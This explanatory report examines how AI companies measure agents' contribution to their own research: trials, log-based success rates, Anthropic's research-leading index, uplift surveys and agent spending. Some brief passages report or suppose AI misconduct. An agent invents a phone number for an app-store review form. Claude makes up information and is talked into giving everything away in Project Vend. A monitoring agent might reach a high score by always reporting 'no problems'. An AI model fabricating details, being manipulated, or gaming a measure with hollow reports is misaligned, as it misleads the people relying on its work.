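Their project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), brings together 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry. In its first trial, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers deliberately kept the programming easy, but the agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy on a web page, fill in Apple's forms and pass Apple's review.

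The agent succeeded in publishing the app in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. It forgot where the correct login details were stored, and it invented a phone number for the review form. The whole trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had responded. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result a month before publishing it, because the same method could flood the store with spam.

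A pass-or-fail score would have recorded a success and missed most of this, including the invented phone number, which an employer might care about more than the app. The total cost would also have been misleading, because a cheaper way of waiting could cut it by more than 90%.

However, one success is very weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on a single attempt. The trial shows that an agent can publish an app, but measuring how often it succeeds would require paying for more attempts.

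Results can also depend heavily on the people involved. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop. Early on, the agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, made-up information and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit every week, but staff at the Wall Street Journal still talked it into giving everything away. An evaluator who tested it only with polite customers would have reached a different conclusion.

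Such tasks are harder for companies to train for than a benchmark, but an evaluator who wants an impressive result can choose a suitable task, do several practice runs and help the agent at the right moments. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much help they allow, publish the agent's logs and report what the agent did at each stage. They accept that these tests are hard to standardise or repeat, and see them as an addition to benchmarks.

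### Doing this inside a company

AI companies are well placed to run both kinds of test, because their researchers make decisions like these every week. For the choice of the next experiment, a company could proceed like this:

1. Before a project starts, the researcher in charge and an agent each write a plan, using the same documents.
2. Someone puts the plans into the same format, removes the names and mixes them with plans from other staff.
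3. At least three researchers who know the area, and didn't write any of the plans, score them separately and state their confidence. They then discuss the plans and score them again, and the company keeps both sets of scores.
4. The company carries out some of the plans, including a few chosen at random from those with low scores.

The last step costs the most, but without it the company would learn only how the plans its experts liked turned out. If the rejected plans did just as well, the experts' scores would be a poor standard for judging the agent.

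With 100 comparisons a quarter, the margin of error would be about ten points each quarter and five points over a year. At an hour each, the comparisons would take two and a half weeks of one person's time every quarter, plus the computing for the experiments. Adding a few old plans to each round would also help. If researchers score them lower than before, their standards have risen, and without this check the company would underestimate how much the agents had improved.

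For longer projects, the company could follow CRUX and record every time a person steps in, why, and for how long. "The agent ran the experiment" means something different if a researcher spent ten minutes on it than if they spent three days, and a month later staff are unlikely to remember accurately how long they spent.

Staff are not neutral judges, since they may recognise a colleague's plan or want their own company's model to do well. Outside raters would be more neutral but would know less about the work. It may also be hard to find plans that people wrote without AI. At a company where Claude writes most of the code, a researcher's plan is probably partly Claude's too. The company could ask some people to work without AI, or it could accept that it is comparing an agent on its own with a person who uses one. Comparing the agent with a person who uses one is more useful for deciding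 whether to let the agent choose the experiments.

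## Success rates on work that staff hand to agents

Staff at AI companies give real work to agents every day, and the software logs what happens. A company can use these logs to measure success on delegated tasks, meaning work that employees choose to hand to an agent. The company doesn't have to write the tasks or pay people to attempt them, and there are plenty of them. In January 2026, seven technical staff at METR produced 5,305 transcripts with Claude Code alone. But the tasks weren't designed as a test. The logs don't show how long a person would have needed, and they leave out the work that staff kept for themselves.

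### From logs to a success rate

Imagine that a researcher asks an agent to fix the broken export button. The agent fixes it, and the researcher replies "great" and asks why yesterday's training run slowed down. The agent looks at the wrong run, the researcher corrects it, and it then finds the cause. To turn thousands of sessions like this into a success rate, a company can follow these steps:

1. Collect the sessions from every tool that staff use.
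2. Split them into tasks. This session contains two, while a large task may run over several sessions.
3. Estimate how long a skilled person would take to do each task without AI, perhaps 30 minutes for the button and three hours for the slow run.
4. Decide whether each task succeeded, failed or had an unclear outcome, and whether anyone had to step in. Here both tasks succeeded, but the agent needed help with the second.
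5. Group the tasks by estimated length or by type of work. A group's unaided success rate is the number of tasks that agents finished successfully without help, divided by the number with a clear outcome.

A person could make the judgments in steps 2 to 4 in a few minutes for one session, but doing so for thousands of sessions would take too long. So a language model makes most of the judgments, and people check a sample.

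### Can a language model judge the logs?

In February, METR (2026) published an exploratory analysis by its researcher Amy Deng of the 5,305 transcripts. Deng wanted to estimate how much time the agents saved, which requires most of the same judgments. GPT-4o first shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions but keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then identified what the user had asked for and which requests had succeeded. It also estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts.

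GPT-5 had to infer success from the user's reactions. A request counted as a success if the user wrote "looks good" or moved on without complaint, and as a failure if the user wrote "that's wrong" or "try again". Failed work counted as zero minutes. Time spent setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced also counted as zero, because someone working without AI wouldn't have had to do either.

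Deng compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members supplied 26 of these for their own transcripts, and one estimated the other eight from the finished code changes and the issues behind them. On average, GPT-5 was within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Most of its errors were overestimates, partly because it tended to count a task as successful when the user closed the session. It also read each transcript separately, so it had no way to detect when a user was retrying something that had failed in an earlier session.

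These errors would matter more for a success rate than for an estimate of time saved. If agents fail at 50 of 100 tasks and users silently give up on ten of those, a judge that counts silence as success will report a success rate of 60% instead of 50%. Deng did not separately test how well GPT-5 distinguished successes from failures.

Deng measured the time people actually spent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time without AI by this total gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for the seven people. The person with the highest savings ran more than two agents at once on average.

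METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff became, partly because people with agents take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in the eight code changes that one person checked. The transcripts also don't cover meetings and other work done without Claude Code, so the gain over a whole day may well be smaller.

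The estimates also depend on which model makes them. Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and had three leading models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken a human. The models agreed almost perfectly on which changes would take longer, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. In a test on 20 pull requests, letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates.

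A factor of 2.5 is large for a company that reports success separately for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, because each band spans only a factor of two. A different judge could put a typical task in a different band. The trend can still be accurate if the company uses the same judge throughout, for the same reason that errors in METR's human timings barely affect its doubling time. If the company changes judges, it has to rescore the old sessions.

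### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) covered work that its research organisation gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI counted everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort the tasks by whether they had succeeded, and grouped them by the estimated time a human would need.

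Success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, but agents needed a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described those hours as the time agents took.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The excluded tasks are probably not a random sample, because it is much easier to check whether a bug fix worked than whether an agent correctly explained a disappointing experiment. So even a measure based on real work may over-represent tasks that a program can check.

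The chart also omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This removes the noisiest results, although a success rate from 50 independent tasks still has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The post gives no error rate for the classifier, and OpenAI acknowledges that such success measures are hard to develop and validate.

On November 18, OpenAI published a second post with the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

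| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the November figures shouldn't be set against the September charts.

Success also varied a lot by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and serves them to users.

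The 79% may partly reflect how often training runs go well. If three quarters of runs have no problems, an agent that always reports "no problems" will be right 75% of the time. How much this matters depends on how OpenAI's classifier scores uneventful runs. A better test would count the real problems the agents caught separately from the false alarms they raised.

The 25% counts only unaided successes, so a task that an agent finishes after one correction falls in the other 75%, though most people wouldn't call it a failure. Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, reported the 75% as the share of complex inference coding tasks that agents fail. Counting corrected tasks as successes could raise the success rate substantially on longer tasks. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October involved an intervention, as in the September data, then agents eventually succeeded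 at over 70% of all tasks of that length, more than twice the unaided rate.

### How the results compare with time horizons

METR's time-horizon formula allows a rough comparison. It needs a slope and a task length for each band. The geometric midpoints of the bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, can serve as the task lengths, and 0.6 can serve as the slope because it is in the middle of the range in METR's original data. The October figures suggest a similar slope of 0.46, since success falls from 46% to 35% when the task length doubles. The March figures give 0.69.

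With a slope of 0.6, the two-to-four-hour band gives a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes in March and 2 hours 21 minutes in October. The four-to-eight-hour band gives 38 minutes and 2 hours 46 minutes for the same months. The horizon therefore doubled every 3.3 to 4.0 months, close to the 3.6 months that METR reported in November.

The horizons are much shorter than METR's, as Naam also found. The gap could come from messier work, differences in how human time is estimated, OpenAI's requirement that nobody step in, or the fact that the logs mix the work of several models. The growth rates are similar, which suggests that agents were improving about as fast on real research work as on METR's tasks, provided that the delegated work stayed about equally difficult.

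### The "research intern"

OpenAI also announced in its September post that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

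The definition is modest in some ways. "Well-defined" excludes most of the difficulty of the two-week experiment described earlier, where someone first has to decide what to try. "Under human direction" allows people to step in. The definition also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. With a horizon of 2.5 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts that an agent working unaided would finish a task of three working days (24 hours) about 12% of the time.

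That is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since an agent that sometimes finishes a three-day task with some help meets the definition, but it makes the claim hard to test. OpenAI could fix this by stating a success rate and a limit on help, for example that the agent finishes half of a random sample of three-day tasks with no more than 30 minutes of a researcher's time. Even then, the agent would be doing a different job from the people around it. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

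### When staff change what they delegate

Suppose some three-hour tasks are easy for an agent, because they come with clear instructions and good tests, and others are hard. Agents succeed at 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. In March, a quarter of the tasks that staff delegate are easy, so the measured success rate is

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10% = 22.5%.

By October, staff have learned what agents are good at, and 70% of the tasks they delegate are easy. The rate is now

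0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 10% = 45%.

The measured rate has doubled, although the agents are no better at either kind of task. Reporting results by task length doesn't solve the problem, because every task in the example takes a person three hours.

These invented figures are deliberately close to OpenAI's 23% and 46%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and data in its September post add to that concern. For that post, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August, output rose in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, the type of work that later had a 79% success rate. If the agents stayed the same, each ten percentage points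 of tasks that shifted from inference code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by 5.4 points.

Changes in what staff delegate can also hide progress. Suppose better agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and staff respond by giving them harder work, so the share of easy tasks falls from 70% to 40%. The measured success rate then drops from 45% to 40%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

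OpenAI says that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found a similar trend outside the company in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Among individual Codex users, the share who made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Splitting success rates by task length removes much of the effect of this shift, but a three-hour task in October may still be vaguer than one in March.

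So we can't tell from the published figures whether changes in delegation made OpenAI's agents look better or worse than they are. These changes seem unlikely to explain the whole increase, because models improved rapidly on fixed sets of tasks over the same months. But they could easily explain a good part of it, or hide an even larger improvement.

### Separating better agents from easier work

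The simplest remedy is to hold the mix of tasks constant in the calculation. In the first example, the company would calculate separate success rates for easy and hard tasks, then weight them by March's proportions in both months. Both months would then come out at 22.5%, correctly showing no improvement. This method adjusts only for differences between tasks that the company has recorded. If staff also start giving agents the easiest of the hard tasks, the adjusted rate will still rise.

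A fixed sample of tasks deals with this better. The company could choose 200 past tasks, save the code, data and documents as they were when the work began, and give the same tasks to each new model. The sample should include work that staff didn't delegate, since that is where agents may be weakest. But old tasks become less representative as the company's research changes. Their solutions are also now part of the company's codebase, so they may end up in the training data of later models. The company would have to keep the sample out of training and replace part of it regularly.

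Re-running old tasks on new models can show how much of a past increase came from the agents. The company gives March's tasks to October's model, and October's tasks to March's model. In this table, the 23% and 46% are OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks, and the other two numbers are invented:

| | March's tasks | October's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| March's model | 23% | 35% |
| October's model | 34% | 46% |

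The newer model does 11 points better on either set of tasks, and the other 12 points of the increase come from the change in tasks. In practice, the company would have to rerun all four combinations of model and task set under the same conditions, because the original sessions were conversations. A researcher might say "not that run, yesterday's", which a new agent couldn't learn from the opening request. Staff may also have learned to write clearer requests by October, which would appear in the table as easier tasks.

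Random assignment keeps staff from choosing which tasks agents get. Researchers list their upcoming tasks before deciding who will do them, and a computer picks some for agents to try alone. The success rate then applies to all the work on the list, instead of only the work that people trust agents with. With 400 tasks, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The agents can work on copies of the code, so a failure wastes computing time but doesn't damage anything.

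Staff can undermine this by leaving tasks off the list. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a related study, a trial that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI, in which some developers held back tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. In a test of agents working alone, people might instead hold back tasks they enjoy or consider too important to risk. Drawing the tasks from existing project plans instead of asking people to volunteer them would help.

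### How much of its research does Claude lead?

Anthropic measures something different, which is the share of all its AI research and development that Claude does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that uses a scale from Epoch AI's list of research tasks:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
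| 1 | Occasionally helps, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates by doing large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads by doing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

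According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much they involved AI, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the index weights tasks by human working time.

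In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, but Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. If staff delegate only 10% of their work to agents, and agents succeed at 90% of those tasks, the log-based success rate will be 90% even though agents lead at most 10% of the research. An agent can also count as "leading" when a person corrects it along the way, but OpenAI would not count such a task as an unaided success.

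Unlike a success rate, the index covers work that staff keep for themselves, so a company can't raise it just by delegating fewer hard tasks. But the index doesn't show how often the work that Claude leads turns out well, and it can rise without any change in the models if staff become more willing to delegate.

The result also depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between levels 3 and 4. If more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above and 26% is at level 4, at least 64% is at level 3. A rater that wrongly moved a tenth of that work up a level would add more than six percentage points to the share that Claude leads. Using a separate Claude model as the rater doesn't rule out these errors, since both models may misjudge the same things. Anthropic could check for them by asking staff to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It plans to let outside evaluators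 monitor measures like this one from inside the company.

The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months may make the improvement look more sudden than it was. Only tasks that reach level 4 count toward the percentage, so many tasks could have been improving within level 3 for months before reaching level 4 at about the same time. The average level, or the full distribution for each month, would show the trend better.

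This makes the index hard to extrapolate. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the date depends on which curve is used. If February's share is taken as 1%, a straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve like the one in METR's formula reaches it in October 2026. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the remaining tasks, such as choosing what to work on, are much harder to automate than the first quarter of tasks.

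## How much faster staff work with AI

Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI. Someone who needs four hours with AI for a job that would take eight without it has an uplift of 2. An agent can lead a quarter of a company's research and still save little time if people spend hours checking its work. Nobody does the same job both with and without AI, so researchers have to estimate one of the two times. They can run a randomised trial, in which chance decides which tasks people may use AI for, or ask people how long the work would have taken without it.

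### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

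The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before they started, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%. So they believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was about 0.84.

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to AI's effect on speed, because the models are long out of date and the developers had only moderate experience with AI and knew their projects unusually well. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured still matters, since it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

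METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The table shows the results METR (2026) published in February, with the change in time converted into uplift.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
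| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial include a small slowdown. But METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher than these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

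Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect on speed. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take five hours each without AI and four and a half with it, and the other four take 20 hours each without AI and two with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 35, an uplift of 3.1. If the developer keeps the four long tasks out of the trial, the measured uplift is 1.1.

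METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put people off. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. People who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, though it says that newer models cause "material acceleration". That seems likely, but the trial provides only weak evidence for it.

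METR has considered several changes. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing tasks, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop people from holding back individual tasks. But the keenest users would be even more likely to refuse, and the study would need more participants to detect the same effect.

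An AI company could require its staff to take part in a trial, but the more AI speeds up their work, the more work the company loses when they go without it. If a researcher is 12 times faster with AI, a month without it loses the company 11 months of work at the old speed. In May 2026, METR (2026) noted that the most relevant experiments other than its own mostly dated from 2024 or earlier. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from asking people how much AI speeds up their work.

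### Faster work and more valuable work

The same METR publication reports a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times faster. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

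A researcher can honestly report a large or a small gain from AI, depending on whether they measure speed or the value of their work. Suppose an analysis that used to fill the researcher's 40-hour week now takes 30 hours with AI. The researcher uses the other 10 hours to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 130 hours, so the researcher is 3.25 times faster. But if the dashboard is worth a tenth as much as the analysis, the week's work is only 1.1 times as valuable as before.

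For a company that wants to know how much AI contributes to its research, the value of the work is closer to what matters, but it is harder to estimate. METR asked people how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and last questions should have given roughly the same uplift, but the answers differed noticeably.

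Seven people gave an uplift in value of at least ten on two or more questions. METR could look at public work that two of them had done with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

The respondents are also unlikely to be typical of technical workers. Many came from METR's professional networks, and only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied. The survey is more useful for showing how much the wording of a question matters than for estimating technical workers' exact uplift from AI.

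### Polls inside AI companies

According to METR, Anthropic's first published surveys each drew on fewer than 20 staff. They appeared in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (documents that describe a model's abilities and risks). Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median uplift of about 2 for Opus 4.6. With 16 respondents, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest, which can be very wide.

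The March 2026 poll about Mythos Preview, which had a median of about four, drew on 130 people, so chance is less of a problem, but respondents could still share the same error. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do, including ones like the dashboard, and estimate how long these would have taken by hand. If so, they would overstate the value of their work, and surveying more people wouldn't correct this.

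In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR thought an earlier survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It cited the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the poll on Mythos Preview, but accepted that surveys are among the best ways to judge the effect of models that outsiders can't use.

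The October 2026 figure of 12 is even weaker evidence. According to Brinsa, it comes from informal polls on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, in which staff voted with emoji reactions. Staff can normally see earlier reactions before adding their own, which may influence their votes. People who get a lot out of AI may also be more likely to vote. And if the average is an ordinary mean, a few very high answers can raise it a lot. For example, if eight people answer 5 and two answer 40, the mean is 12, although the typical answer is 5.

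The first METR trial is not a sound basis for correcting the 12. Developers in that trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for that would turn the 12 into 8, but there is no reason to expect the same error from people with different models, more experience and different work. The polls do show fairly clearly that Anthropic's staff feel much faster than they did in the spring.

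OpenAI's November post also covers researchers' views of AI, the amount of code changed and the number of experiments run. Having all three measures for the same organisation is useful because a rise in reported uplift is more believable if the amount of finished work rises too.

METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they prioritize surveying managers or people who study productivity over the researchers themselves. It also suggests asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them. METR's own respondents said they would sacrifice a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but they knew that nobody would hold them to it.

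### From a personal speedup to a project

Even if an uplift of 12 is accurate for some of the work, projects would not finish 12 times sooner. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the two-week experiment's ten working days. The next table shows what happens if AI makes only the coding 12 times faster, and if it makes everything the researcher does 12 times faster.

| Part of the project | Without AI | Coding 12 times faster | All human work 12 times faster |
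|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing the experiment | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 0.1 days |
| Writing code | 4 days | 0.3 days | 0.3 days |
| Waiting for the training run | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Analysing and discussing the results | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | 0.1 days |
| Total | 10 days | 6.3 days | 3.6 days |
| Project speedup | – | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |

The middle result follows directly from Amdahl's law:

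1 / (0.6 + 0.4/12) ≈ 1.6.

Speeding up the coding further would hardly help. Even if coding took no time, the project would take six days, so its overall speedup could not exceed 1.67 times.

In the last column, the training run takes up most of the remaining time. Helping researchers work faster doesn't speed up the computers, although AI might shorten the run indirectly by finding a more efficient way to train the model. Researchers may also have to wait for a turn on the computers or for a colleague to review the work. An AI model with good enough judgment could directly speed up choosing what to try, but in the middle column that step takes as long as before because the agent only writes code.

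These proportions are invented, and real ones vary between projects. An experiment on a tiny model may involve almost no waiting, while a large training run can take weeks. So a company can't convert the average uplift from a staff poll into a speedup for its projects unless it knows how people spend their time and how long they wait.

### Experiments that people used to skip

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same project as before, only faster. But when coding takes less time, people do more of it. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they were trying far more ideas with AI.

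Suppose a team used to test five ideas every two weeks, each with a 10% chance of working, and now has time to test 15. The ten extra ideas are ones it would have skipped, so they are less promising, and each has a 4% chance. On average, the team used to find 0.5 ideas that worked every two weeks and now finds 0.9. It runs three times as many experiments and gets 1.8 times as many successes, even if no single training run finishes any sooner. The company needs enough computing power for the extra runs.

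Kwa (2026) tried to account for such changes by estimating uplift from the code that people produce. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Kwa asked what this increase would imply about research output if the new code were as good as the old.

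The simplest version uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. If code output rises by a factor *M*, other work stays the same, and coding took up a share β of the researcher's time before AI, then

uplift = *M*^β.

If *M* is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Under this formula, unlike Amdahl's law, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher can run more experiments instead of thinking longer about each one.

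Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers should spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding very productive to reach eight times the output. If it is a good substitute, they should spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup per hour is enough.

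The eightfold rise in lines of code means that people at Anthropic are using much more code for each hour of other work, unless the line counts are badly misleading. In the extreme case where research always needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each initially takes half the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would then fill all of the researchers' time.

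Lines of code may be a somewhat misleading measure of how much faster staff work with AI. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. Some of the code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. People may write such code because doing so has become fun.

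In another version of the model, AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, which gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. If the new code is also 1.83 times as wordy as the old, the range falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's overall guess for coding agents alone is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Including AI's help with other work would raise the estimate. The median answer of four in the March poll therefore looks too high but not absurd.

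### Why 12 and 2 could both be right

Kwa also considers how uplift affects the whole company's research, using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the speedup would be the uplift raised to the power 0.55 if computing power stayed the same. An uplift of 2.8 would then make research 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 would double its speed. An uplift of 12 would make research almost four times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

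Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a much higher requirement of around 10 for doubling the speed of improvement. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to do so at perhaps two to three times the old rate to double the overall speed.
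2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the higher speed therefore takes more and more uplift, which brings the estimate to around 10.

Cotra notes that this closely matches the Slack polls, but says the true requirement could be substantially higher or lower. The match is only weak support for the Slack figure of 12, because Cotra's estimate depends on rough assumptions at every step. Cotra's figure of 10 also means that researchers do everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading, while someone who voted for 12 on Slack may have had only the last few coding tasks in mind.

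### What uplift shows about long and messy tasks

An agent can do well on tests and still not speed people up much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's software tasks, yet developers who mostly used that model and its predecessor worked more slowly on their own projects with AI than without it. Those projects had high standards and years of history, and the model lacked the developers' knowledge of that history.

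A large uplift is also possible with an agent that can't handle messy work. In the middle column of the table, the researcher chooses the experiment, and the agent only writes code to a clear description. Kwa quotes Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview, which placed the acceleration mainly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

Measuring the speed of whole projects could also show time saved outside coding. In the example, six of the project's ten days don't involve coding, so faster coding alone can't make it more than 1.67 times faster. If similar projects started finishing 2.5 times faster, they would take four days, and at least two of the six days saved must have come from work other than coding. The company could then check whether AI had helped with choosing and analysing experiments, or whether the company had bought more computers or chosen smaller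 projects.

A researcher might report an uplift of 12 because an agent writes each piece of code in minutes and the researcher does everything else. Another might report the same figure because an agent carries out an entire experiment, from choosing it to judging the result, and needs an hour of supervision for every 12 hours the researcher would have spent. Only the second agent can do long and messy work, and a measure of uplift would have to include how long each part took and how much a person contributed to distinguish the two.

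## Company-wide indicators: spending on agents and the pace of model improvement

Companies can avoid some of the problems with staff estimates by using company-wide totals. Their accounts and logs record how much money, computing power and staff time goes into research, and how much code and how many experiments it produces. Tests of each new model roughly indicate what the research achieved.

### Spending on agents

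For its September post, OpenAI ranked its researchers by how much they used coding agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the one at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. According to the programmer Willison (2026), OpenAI's chart shows the median close to zero in February, about $50 a day in April and about $150 in June. It stayed at that level into July, then roughly quadrupled by late August. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

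Willison's best guess is that spending rose sharply when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase may reflect higher prices, because OpenAI values the computing at the API prices that outside customers pay. If a new model costs twice as much per token as the old one, spending doubles even if the agents do the same work. API prices also normally include a profit margin, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than these figures.

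OpenAI's November post also compares agent use with the cost of human labour. This ratio helps show how far a company has moved from paying people to paying for computing. If a researcher costs the company $2,000 per working day, agents that use $600 of computing a day cost 30% as much as the researcher, and agents that use $7,000 cost 3.5 times as much. A company wouldn't keep paying the higher amount unless it thought the agents were useful. But the researchers who start the agents don't pay for them, so a month of heavy spending may only mean that people are trying out a new model.

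OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time was less than the total time people worked. An hour of an agent's time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI gained 3.1 researchers for each one it employs. An agent that spends six hours repeating a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours fixing a serious fault.

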